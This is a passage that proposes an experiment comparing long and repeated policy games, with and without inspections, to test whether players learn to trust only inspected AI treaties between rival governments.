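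Researchers could test both the worry and the reply with three kinds of session of equal length. Some groups would play one long game, others would play a short game twice under the same rules, and the rest would play the short game twice with inspections added the second time. Before and after the session, all players would estimate how likely rival governments are to keep an AI treaty with inspections and how likely they are to keep one without. If the single long game lowers both estimates, that would support the critics' worry. After a second game with inspections, players who have understood the lesson should raise only their estimate for the treaty with inspections. If they raise both estimates, they have merely become more optimistic.
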